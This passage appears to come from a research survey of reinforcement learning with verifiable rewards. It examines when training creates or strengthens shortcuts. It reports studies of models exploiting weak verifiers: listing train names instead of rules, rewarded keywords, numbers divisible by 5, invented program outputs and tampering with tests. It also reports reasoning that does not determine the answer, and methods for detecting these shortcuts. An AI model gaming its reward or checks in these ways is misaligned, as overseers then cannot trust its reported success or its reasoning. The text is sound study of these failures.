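Testing both models with several prompts and templates guards against choosing one that suits only the trained model. Researchers who compare each model at its best prompt should choose that prompt on separate problems, because the highest of several test scores may be partly due to luck.

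Another control is to train a copy of the model with a reward for format alone. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, this produced a gain of 13.8 points, nearly half the gain from true rewards. Some of that gain may have had another cause, because the model also began to write code more often. Chang and colleagues used the opposite control. They rewarded correct answers in any format, which removes the direct incentive to change the format. If lenient accuracy still rises under that reward, better formatting is unlikely to be the explanation.

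## Does rewarding only the final answer strengthen heuristics?

A model can learn to give correct answers more often, and in a readable format, while still relying on heuristics. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, looked for such heuristics on two problems that short programs can solve exactly. The same reward improved the model's whole solution on one problem but only the final number on the other.

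### Two problems with one best solution

In activity scheduling, the model has to choose as many activities as possible without any overlap. One of the problems lists five.

| Activity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at | 06:09 | 07:13 | 07:29 | 08:24 | 04:48 |
| Finishes at | 07:24 | 08:23 | 09:28 | 10:18 | 06:14 |

The standard method sorts the activities by finish time, which gives 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, and then takes each one that doesn't overlap the last one taken. It takes 5, skips 1, takes 2, skips 3 and takes 4. The best schedule is therefore 5, 2, 4, so the answer is 3.

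The other problem is the longest increasing subsequence. The model has to find the longest selection of numbers from a list in which each number is larger than the one before. It may skip numbers but not reorder them. In 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that selection is 335, 452, 606, so the rows are 3, 4, 5 and the answer is again 3. A standard method compares each number with all the earlier ones to find the longest selection ending at that number.

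The final number is easy to guess. If ten different numbers are in random order, the longest increasing subsequence has length 4 in 44% of cases, so a model could often be right from the length of the list alone. Alam and Rastogi therefore also asked for the row numbers, and kept only problems with exactly one best selection. A list of 16 rows has more than 65,000 possible selections, so a model is unlikely to guess the right one. Having only one best selection also ensures that the program never rejects an equally good alternative. An exact match shows that the model solved the whole problem, but not which method it used.

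They generated 2,000 problems of each type, with 5 to 16 rows, and used different list lengths for training and testing. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 120 updates and drew 256 answers to each test problem.

### One reward, two outcomes

The answer-only reward checked the final number and ignored the list of rows. On scheduling, both improved.

| Scheduling, 256 attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
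|---|---|---|
| Most common number is correct | 24% | 68% |
| Most common sequence is correct | 0.4% | 34% |
| At least one sequence is correct | 14% | 64% |

Before training, the model almost always gave the right number at least once, but that means little because so few answers are possible. The gain in exact sequences is more impressive because the reward did not depend on them. Writing out a good schedule probably helped the model count its activities correctly. Some of the gain may come from a change in format, since the answer key lists activities by finish time and a correct schedule in another order counts as wrong.

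On the subsequence task, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only a short answer. Its most common number was right more often than before training, but its accuracy on the exact sequence remained poor. It also gave nearly the same number on every attempt, so allowing 256 attempts solved hardly more problems than taking the most common number. The poor sequences suggest a heuristic but don't prove one, because the model got no reward for the sequence and may simply have written it carelessly.

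The break-even rule for two competing strategies may explain why the tasks differ. For 16 numbers, the standard subsequence method needs 120 comparisons. A model that gets each comparison right 99% of the time would get all 120 right in only 30% of attempts, so a good guess at the numerical answer could earn more reward. Scheduling needs only a sort and one pass through the list. This is a conjecture, since Alam and Rastogi didn't measure how often each strategy succeeds.

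They also tried to preserve the reasoning on subsequences by giving 10% of the reward for following the requested format, which included a reasoning section. Responses stayed about as long as before training, but accuracy ended up similar to that of the terse model. Nearly every response contained Python code, up from 35.1%, but the model didn't work through the code to find the answer.

Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate on both tasks but changed in similar ways under the answer-only reward. Half of the prompts for each task included a hint naming a suitable method, but the hint did not significantly affect accuracy.

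### Do predictable answers reveal a heuristic?

To find out what the models relied on, Alam and Rastogi tried to predict their subsequence answers from simple features of each list. These included its length, the spread of its values, the share of neighbouring pairs that increase, and the results of simplified search methods. They fitted a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, on about three quarters of the problems and tested it on the rest. The measure of fit is

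R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the model's answer, ŷ the forest's prediction and ȳ the average answer. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on always predicting the average.

| Training reward | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −0.002 | 2.745 |
| Answer only | 0.741 | 0.269 |
| Exact sequence | 0.781 | 0.289 |
| Partial credit for sequence | 0.841 | 0.227 |
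| Answer and format | 0.867 | 0.209 |

Alam and Rastogi take this as a sign that training amplifies heuristics. But the answers of a model that solved every problem properly would also be predictable from these features, because the correct answers depend on them. One feature comes from a search that keeps only three partial selections at a time, which should often find the correct answer on such short lists. Alam and Rastogi don't report how well the features predict the correct answers, so a high R² could come from either a heuristic or a sound method.

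The table gives another reason for doubt, because the models trained on whole sequences found many more correct sequences, yet their answers were more predictable than the answer-only model's. The base model's low score may mostly reflect inconsistency, since no feature of a problem can predict answers that vary at random between attempts.

Problems on which a heuristic gives the wrong answer would be a better test. In the list that starts with 797, for example, counting the numbers that exceed everything before them gives 1, while the correct answer is 3. If a model gave the heuristic's wrong answer on many such lists, that would be much stronger evidence that it was using the heuristic.

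### Rewarding the whole sequence

Alam and Rastogi next rewarded the list of rows instead of the number. One version gave a reward only for an exact match. The other gave a reward equal to the share of the list that was correct before the first error, minus 0.1 if the length was wrong. If the correct list is 5, 2, 4, the response 5, 2 gets 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57. The table shows how often the most common of 256 answers was correct.

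| Task and output | Without a sequence reward | Exact match | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, number | 68% | 74% | 75% |
| Scheduling, sequence | 34% | 72% | 71% |
| Subsequence, number | 58% | 63% | 70% |
| Subsequence, sequence | about 8% | 42% | 40% |

Both rewards still depend only on the output, but that output is much harder to guess. A heuristic that often gives the right length will rarely give the right rows, so it loses most of its advantage over working out the solution.

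Even the models that produced good schedules did not clearly follow the standard method. Their responses often opened with a list of activities labeled as sorted. The list was exactly right in 0.17% of cases before training, 0.43% after answer-only training, and about 2% after training on sequences. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorting step does not reliably determine the schedule.

But an imperfect sort can still be useful. In the example above, the order 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 is wrong but leads to the same schedule. After training with the exact-match reward, the longest correctly ordered block covered about half of the list on average, up from a quarter before training. Changing the sorted list and checking whether the schedule changes would show more directly whether the model uses it.

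When only the sort was rewarded, the model learned to submit the whole sorted list as its schedule, overlaps included, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Adding rewards for the number and the sequence restored accuracy but did not improve the sorting. In another test, the model trained on sorting first and then switched to the answer-only reward. It recovered when the switch came after 10 updates, but after 30 it failed to improve even on the training problems. If every rollout submits the full list, GRPO has no correct response to reinforce.

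### When written reasoning stops mattering

Other models have also lost their written reasoning. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, found that a 7-billion-parameter audio model's responses shrank towards zero length under ordinary GRPO. The researchers kept response length stable by combining a reward for reasoning quality, which alone favours longer responses, with a length penalty.

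Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied agents, models that act over several turns, on tasks such as grid puzzles and online shopping. Reasoning became shorter in all eight training runs they compared. They also found that it could turn into templates that varied in wording but hardly depended on the problem. They attribute the templates to problems on which all rollouts earn similar rewards, because the task then provides little signal and general penalties in the training objective dominate the update. But reasoning also became shorter in the one run that used their remedy, which filters out such problems, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't prove that a model is using a template.

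A more direct test is whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at each point and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 logic, mathematics and other tasks. After training, the importance of the reasoning had fallen on 19 tasks and was close to zero on 18, meaning the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

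They also tested whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. On tasks where both measures ended low, a copy trained to answer immediately did slightly better than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the one trained to reason scored about 18 points higher. So the written steps were unnecessary on some tasks, but this doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut there, because a network can do a sound calculation without writing it out.

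On eight tasks with little useful reasoning, the importance score rose from about 0.05 to 0.4 when the model was trained to imitate 64 worked explanations before RLVR. Directly rewarding important or self-sufficient reasoning also worked, without reducing accuracy. The model can apparently learn to use its written steps even when the ordinary reward does not lead it to.

Answer-only rewards can also make reasoning longer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models in a mode that skips their usual long reasoning. As the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Much of the gain came from reactivating patterns from the model's long-reasoning mode, in which it scored 74%. Within groups of responses to the same question, GRPO favoured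 those that more closely resembled that mode's output. Written reasoning seems to grow where it earns more reward and the model can already produce it.

A model may also use a sound method only on familiar problems. Pang and Wang (2026, *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to read a function's code and find two inputs that would produce a given output. The reward depended only on whether the inputs were correct. On new functions of familiar difficulty, the trained model derived its answers step by step in 85% of responses and was about 90% accurate. On three harder sets, it did so in fewer than half of its responses and mostly tried possible inputs one after another. Accuracy fell to 6% when the input and output had different lengths, which never happened in training.

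Mixing in problems with exactly one valid input nearly doubled the use of derivation on the harder sets and improved accuracy on them, but hardly changed accuracy on familiar problems. Rewarding the answer can therefore teach a sound method, but success on familiar problems does not show that the model will keep using that method on unfamiliar ones.

### Confidence without looking at the video

Video questions allow a clearer test, because researchers can remove or replace the evidence that a model is supposed to use. In *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR*, Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with GRPO on 20,000 questions. For one test, they replaced the key parts of each video with generated clips that no longer supported the original answer, and added "None of the above" as the correct option. As training went on, the rate at which the model chose the original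 answer on the edited videos moved closer to its accuracy on the unedited ones. A text-based shortcut would produce this sort of result, although part of it could come from a growing tendency to avoid "None of the above".

They then measured how much the video reduced the model's uncertainty. The model read the question and the correct response, once with the video and once without, and they averaged the entropy of its predictions for the next token. Their measure of visual dependence is

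visual gap = entropy without video − entropy with video

Entropy with the video fell during training, so the model became more confident. The gap also fell, so entropy without the video fell even faster. Liang and colleagues conclude that the added confidence came increasingly from the text. An analysis of the training updates supported this conclusion, because the updates' effect on uncertainty became less specific to the video.

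A shrinking gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because the gap can never exceed the entropy without video. Suppose entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.5 without the video and from 0.6 to 0.2 with it. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, yet the video now removes 60% of the uncertainty instead of 40%. The test with replaced clips is better evidence because it shows which answer the model chooses when the video and the text disagree.

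Their remedy, BSPO, changes how much credit each token receives. It shuffles a fifth of the video frames and measures how much each token's prediction changes. It also has the model summarise what distinguished its correct responses from its wrong ones, and checks which tokens fit that summary. Tokens that depend on the video and fit the summary get more credit in a correct response, while tokens that do neither get a larger penalty in a wrong one. The adjustment is at most 20% in either direction and never turns a reward into a penalty.

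Averaged over six video benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.5% before training, 65.5% after GRPO and 68.7% after BSPO. Removing either part of BSPO lowered the score to about 66.7%. During BSPO training, the visual gap grew, and the model became more accurate on the original videos and chose fewer outdated answers on the altered ones. Training used shuffled frames but the test used generated clips, so the improvement wasn't limited to the kind of change seen in training.

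A study of still images suggests that changing the questions can work without changing the reward. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on geometry problems with every image replaced by a plain grey one. When tested with real images, the 3-billion-parameter model had improved about half as much as a copy trained on real images, and the 7-billion-parameter model 78% as much as its copy. Much of the improvement on such benchmarks therefore doesn't come from learning to see better.

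Training longer on real images made the smaller model worse at finding named points in a plot, even as its geometry score rose from 17.5% to about 44%. The larger model got slightly better at finding points in a shorter run, so the decline may not be general. The main experiments on heuristics and lost reasoning described here may not generalize either, because they all trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, usually on a narrow set of tasks.

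Ye and colleagues then wrote questions that the model couldn't answer without searching the image, such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. Training with the same kind of reward for correctness and format raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots with more points than any in training. A copy trained on grey images gained almost nothing. When a caption revealed the answer during training, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds, although the images and the reward were the same.

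## Can training create reliance on verifier loopholes or prompt cues?

When a trained model relies on a heuristic, it is often unclear how much it did so before training. Several groups have therefore planted a weakness in the verifier or the prompts and compared similar training runs with and without it. These experiments show fairly clearly that RLVR can create reliance on a loophole, although the model often already had the behaviour that exploits it.

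### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues took their train puzzles from SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 logic tasks in 20 levels of difficulty. In the smallest example in their paper, the two trains are train0, which has a red car and goes east, and train1, which has a blue car and goes west. The model is prompted to write a minimal logic rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one. In plain English, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car", while the shortcut answer is "train0 goes east, train1 goes west".

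A weak verifier that checks only the labels accepts both the rule and the list. The renaming test distinguishes them by checking the same answer again after train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The rule still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it uses the old names, so it counts as a shortcut. The model never sees the renamed puzzle, so the failure can't mean that the second puzzle was harder. The test also detects lists disguised as general rules, such as a formula GPT-5 wrote for one puzzle that named individual cars.

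The table gives results for some of the models. A rule counts as found only if it survives the renaming.

| Model | Rules found, hardest quarter of tasks | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
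| Olmo 3 7B | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

(The paper's own table gives 83 for GPT-5 mini at high effort, and its text gives 84.)

Of the 498 shortcuts counted in the paper's text, 458 came from the harder half of the puzzle levels. GPT-5 nano produced about three quarters of the total, but the remaining shortcuts were also concentrated in the harder levels.

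Higher reasoning effort made GPT-5 mini better at finding rules, but also more likely to take the shortcut of writing a list when it found none. In the hardest quarter of tasks, it failed to find a rule on roughly 190 of 250 at medium effort and wrote a list on 18 of those. At high effort, it failed on 140 and wrote a list on 59 of those.

### What the comparison between models can't establish

None of the models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut, so they conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with it. That conclusion is weaker than the counts make it appear, partly because the classification is uncertain. The paper acknowledges that it presumes how OpenAI's models were trained.

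It is also doubtful that Ministral, a family of small models from the French company Mistral, belongs among the reasoning models without RLVR, where Helff and colleagues place it. According to the company's technical report, *Ministral 3* (2026), the reasoning versions were trained with GRPO on mathematics, code and visual problems. The recipe comes from *Magistral* (2025), which describes rewards from a rule-based answer check and from running code on tests. The instruction-following versions skipped that stage. So the Ministral models in the comparison either had RLVR or were not the reasoning versions. In addition, only about half of their answers had valid syntax, which left fewer chances for a list to pass the weak verifier.

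The two original Olmo 3 models also weaken the conclusion, because both were trained with RLVR and neither produced a shortcut. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training, produced 13 in 1,000. That fits the idea that more training against imperfect verifiers encourages shortcuts, but the number is small and comes from one pair of models. The model families also differ in size, data and response length, any of which could affect how often they resort to a list.

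### Two runs that differed only in the verifier

A controlled experiment in the same paper gives much better evidence about cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo 3 7B, taken from before its RLVR stage, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. They used the same training settings for both, but rewarded one copy using the weak verifier and the other using the verifier that renames the trains. Throughout both runs, they scored the answers with both verifiers, with a maximum score of 10.

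In the run with the weak verifier, the weak verifier's score and the renaming score rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's score then kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. In the run with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

The two runs differed only in their verifiers, so the weak verifier probably caused the gap. There was only one run of each kind, but a gap that large and steady is unlikely to be noise. The model's reliance on train names was close to zero for the first half of training, so training created this shortcut rather than amplifying an existing one.

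The paper doesn't report how often the starting model listed trains, so the 250-step delay has at least two possible explanations. Lists may have been very rare at first and needed time to spread. Under the break-even rule, they should eventually spread because a complete list always passes the weak verifier, while an attempt at a rule often fails. Alternatively, the model may have sampled lists from the start but gained little from them until it had learned the rules it could learn. The experiment covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of puzzle.

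### Tags that set off a needless search

A prompt can also contain a misleading feature even when the verifier works properly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent that could search the web or run Python. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which usually require a search, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is more useful. The researchers attached an irrelevant tag to every factual question but to no mathematics problems. After 30 steps of GRPO, they added the same tag to new mathematics problems and counted how often the model searched.

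The table shows the percentage of searches on mathematics problems with and without each tag. DeepMath is the harder of the two sets.

| Tag in training | DeepMath, with / without | GSM8K, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web-index source | 22.6 / 2.7 | 40.1 / 0.9 |
| The word "REFERENCE" in brackets | 9.5 / 1.8 | 21.3 / 1.2 |
| Request to put the answer in tags | 23.4 / 1.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 |

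The largest effect is the 39.2-point rise on GSM8K. Before training, the model searched on fewer than 1% of these problems, with or without a tag. In a copy trained on the same questions without tags, adding tags made a difference of at most 1.8 points. The pairing in the training data therefore created the reliance.

These searches did not always harm the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it, so testing only final answers would barely have revealed the change. With the request for answer tags, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

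Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, pairing the mathematics problems with tags that suggest Python, such as a code notebook header. On factual questions from the training source, these tags raised Python use by at most 5.2 points, hardly more than the 4.1 points in a copy trained without that tag. They attribute the difference between the two arrangements to how well the agent had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. The agent had learned to use search well but had made little progress with Python, so there was no reliable behaviour for the tag to trigger. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only two tools.

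The meaning of the tag also matters. When the researchers put the Python-like tags on the factual questions, which the agent did learn, the tags added no more than 3.5 points of needless searching. If the model had learned only which strings accompany which questions, an arbitrary marker would presumably have worked equally well. Pretraining had probably linked words such as "reference" with looking things up. This link had no visible effect on the untrained model, but training seems to have made the model rely on it.

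### How often the tag has to be right

Yang and colleagues tested how consistent the pairing must be by moving some of the tags to mathematics problems. They ran this test only for the request for answer tags.

| Tagged training questions that were factual | Added searches, DeepMath | Added searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
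| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect disappears between 80% and 70%. One would expect such a sharp change near a break-even point, but each row comes from a single training run, and other tags might have a different threshold. It is still encouraging that a minority of counterexamples was enough to stop the shortcut from forming.

Yang and colleagues also found a remedy that leaves the tags where they are. They had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, meaning that a competent model could not answer the question correctly without that tool. The reward became

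total reward = task reward − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls

where the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with one needless search now earns 0.5, and one with two earns nothing. Under the original reward all three versions earn 1, so GRPO has no reason to prefer the answer without a search.

With the new reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the tagged mathematics problems. Its accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems was about 92%, compared with 82% to 86% without the penalty. The published accuracy figures for this reward cover only mathematics, so it is unclear whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches on factual questions. The penalty also depends on the judge, which acts as a second verifier and makes its own errors.

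### Committing to an answer early

Needless searches are easy to count, but a model that copies an answer may surround it with convincing reasoning. Zhang and colleagues looked for a sign of this in how early the model settles on its answer. They tested three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families, in three settings:

- **A stated hint.** The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is the correct one. The model gets no special training.
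- **A hidden hint.** The model trains with RLVR on problems that give the answer away. In mathematics the question number is the answer, and in code the solution stands at the top of the prompt without explanation.
- **A biased verifier.** The prompts are normal, but the verifier used in RLVR also accepts any number divisible by 5 in mathematics, or any answer containing a 2 in code.

To measure commitment, the researchers interrupt the model after each reasoning step and add text that forces it to answer at once. They don't need the answer itself, only the probabilities p_i that the model gives to each possible next token. Confidence is the negative entropy of those probabilities,

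C = Σ p_i log p_i

which rises towards zero as the model becomes more certain. They plot C over the course of the reasoning and take the area under the curve. A large area means that the model was confident early.

Shortcut responses usually had larger areas than responses that did not need the hint or loophole. The table shows the range of AUROC across the three models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, and guessing would give 0.5.

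| Setting | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Stated hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Hidden hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Biased verifier | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

The method therefore works well in mathematics but only moderately well in code. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to code's longer answers, where the first token is less predictive of the rest.

Having GPT-4o read the reasoning to detect shortcuts worked less well than the confidence measure. On hidden hints in mathematics, GPT-4o reached F1 scores of about 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for the confidence measure. (F1 combines the share of shortcuts a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right.) On hidden hints in code, GPT-4o scored below 0.4. Another method samples eight answers at each step and measures how often they agree. It matched or beat the confidence measure on most of the mathematics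 comparisons but took more than ten times as long.

Early confidence suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, since a model may also be sure of an easy answer from the start. The researchers chose the threshold for turning the score into a yes-or-no verdict using labelled examples of shortcuts, which a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have. Detection was also harder at checkpoints where the model had only begun to exploit the hint, which is when a developer would most want a warning.

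The shortcuts had a different source in each of the three settings. The models followed the professor's hint without any extra training, so that tendency was already present, and the experiment doesn't test whether RLVR would strengthen it. The reliance on question numbers came from a pattern in the training data that the researchers say the original model could not detect. The preference for multiples of 5 came from the verifier.

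Two responses show that a model can still reason correctly after such training but give a wrong final answer. One problem asks how many of 93 students take only mathematics. A model trained with hidden hints received the problem without a hint and worked out the correct answer, 39, but then changed it to 28, citing "typical problem constraints". In an algebra problem with the answer 16, a model trained with the biased verifier found the two correct terms, 1 and 15, but gave 15 as its answer, which is divisible by 5.

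### Which loopholes take hold

Not every loophole has such effects. To investigate why some do and others don't, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their verifier accepted correct answers and, in some runs, any response containing a chosen word. The table shows percentage accuracy on new problems after 500 training steps.

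| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Also accepts "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Also accepts "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With "Certainly", the models started with that word and then mostly solved the problem properly. Accuracy stalled because almost every response earned the reward, which left little to learn from. With "python", they wrote code instead of their usual solutions and made up its output. In the example above, the model invented a result of about −33.05, when the correct answer is 79.637. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, which makes this one of the few such results at that size.

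Egashira and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on how common the rewarded phrase is before training and on whether it tends to accompany correct answers. For the second, they use a quantity called conditional advantage. If S is the set of rollouts that contain the phrase, then

conditional advantage = (1/|S|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the rollouts y in S

where A* is the advantage that an accurate verifier would have given. It is positive if responses with the phrase are better than average. The researchers trained Olmo 3 7B on 51 different three-word phrases, one per run, and give four as examples.

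| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Rewarding the phrase "reason step by" taught the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The phrase "Let me verify" was about half as common as "reason step by" at the start of training. When that phrase was rewarded instead, the model stopped using it and ended up about as accurate as one trained with a correct verifier.

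The simple two-strategy model doesn't predict that. A response containing the phrase always earns the reward, so the phrase should spread however rare it is. But correct answers also earn the reward, and the model being trained was quickly becoming more accurate. By the time a rare phrase could have spread, it may no longer have offered any advantage. Rising accuracy could also explain why the models stopped exploiting "python" when the verifier rewarded it only half the time. Once a model can solve most of the problems, an honest attempt earns more reward on average than that loophole.

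A loophole also has no effect if the model never produces the behaviour that exploits it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did not write "python" once during training, and its results matched those from an accurate verifier. So the faulty verifier creates the reliance by reinforcing a behaviour the model produces, which in these experiments came from the model's earlier training. The invented program outputs closely resemble the code-writing habit that Shao and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

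Other attempts to produce reliance on loopholes have had mixed results. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how reward hacking emerges. The research group found it harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning, and suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a hack over from one coding problem to another. Verifier faults that differ from problem to problem may be hard to exploit for the same reason. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which leaky tests for short Python problems accepted some wrong programs. The leaks raised the training reward, but held-out accuracy did not change and the effect did not grow over 800 steps.

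In the survey's clearest case of amplification, Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models to imitate another model's solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests, and then applied reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Reinforcement learning strengthened a tendency that the earlier examples had introduced. But two of eight models also learned to cheat without having seen such examples, so the numbers are too small to show that the examples made cheating more likely. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after seeing them. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model, so there is little evidence on how readily other model families learn to exploit loopholes.

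## Can training make a model abandon a shortcut?

RLVR should weaken a shortcut only if using it lowers the model's reward, and on ordinary training problems it may never do so. Matched tests before and after training show whether the model has actually stopped using the shortcut.

### Changing the numbers

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) provides such a test for mathematics by turning competition problems into templates. In one problem, two cyclists set out towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and the task is to find how far from the first city they meet. The template lets the speeds vary, so a model that has only memorized the published answer, 27 miles, will usually be wrong. The benchmark includes up to five versions of each suitable problem from the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

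The abstract reports that the scores of models trained with reinforcement learning fell by an average of 47.9% on the AMC, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These figures overstate the case against training for two reasons. First, they come from a strict score, which gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version. A model that solves each of five versions 80% of the time, with independent errors, solves all five only 33% of the time, even if it never relied on the original numbers. Second, the averages match those of six 7-billion-parameter models in the results, one of which is the base model. On the AMC and AIME 2025, the base model's score fell by a larger share than any trained model's. Without the base model, the average drop on the AMC is 38.5%.

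Average accuracy over all versions is a less strict score and a fairer test of reliance on the shortcut. Four of the trained models came from applying reinforcement learning directly to one of two base models, so they are the best matches for comparison. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original problems, then on the altered ones.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
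| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 36.9 → 22.7 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 4.8 → 3.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 61.4 → 52.2 | 23.8 → 20.4 | 12.5 → 11.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 → 54.4 | 34.0 → 22.3 | 9.2 → 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 33.4 → 27.4 | 8.8 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 2.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 → 85.7 | 51.7 → 50.9 | 37.3 → 32.2 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 → 73.9 | 55.6 → 46.9 | 26.5 → 25.2 |

Models kept most of the accuracy they gained from training when the numbers in the problems were changed. On AIME 2024, DAPO-Qwen-32B gained 42.9 points on the original problems and 43.0 on the altered ones. The clearest exception is Oat-Zero-7B, which gained 23.2 points on the original problems from the same exam but only 14.4 on the altered ones.

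Whether training reduced reliance on the original numbers depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the score. In twelve comparisons, covering four trained models on three exams, the trained model lost a smaller share of its score than its base model in ten, but fewer points in only five. On the AMC, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B lost 6.0 points, or 18% of its score, while the trained DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 6.6 points, or 7%. Overall, training seems more likely to have left the shortcut alone than to have removed or amplified it.

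The exams have only 30 or 40 problems each, so many of these differences could be noise. A base model that scores 3.5% can drop by at most 3.5 points. New numbers can also make a problem harder, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with recall.

A toy experiment in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) was less encouraging. A small model had to navigate a graph, and each prompt included distracting context that correlated with the right action. During pretraining, accuracy did not differ systematically between the problems later used for reinforcement learning and the evaluation problems. A gap opened during reinforcement learning, which may have come from the distracting context or from memorising the training problems.

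### Changing the rules

A harder test is to change the rules of the task. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts both text and images.

In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and "east" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule, so the model could adapt by reading it.

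Both methods started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT. The table gives success rates for cards and the percentage of correct steps for navigation, all under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
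| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning also helped when the task's appearance changed. Reinforcement learning on black cards raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT on black cards lowered it to 13.7%.

The gains on cards with new rules are small, and they seem to depend on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. Reinforcement learning added 5.99 points under the new rule with ten rounds of checking, but only 0.48 with one round. Most of the RLVR experiments described so far allow a single attempt, so the smaller figure is the closer comparison.

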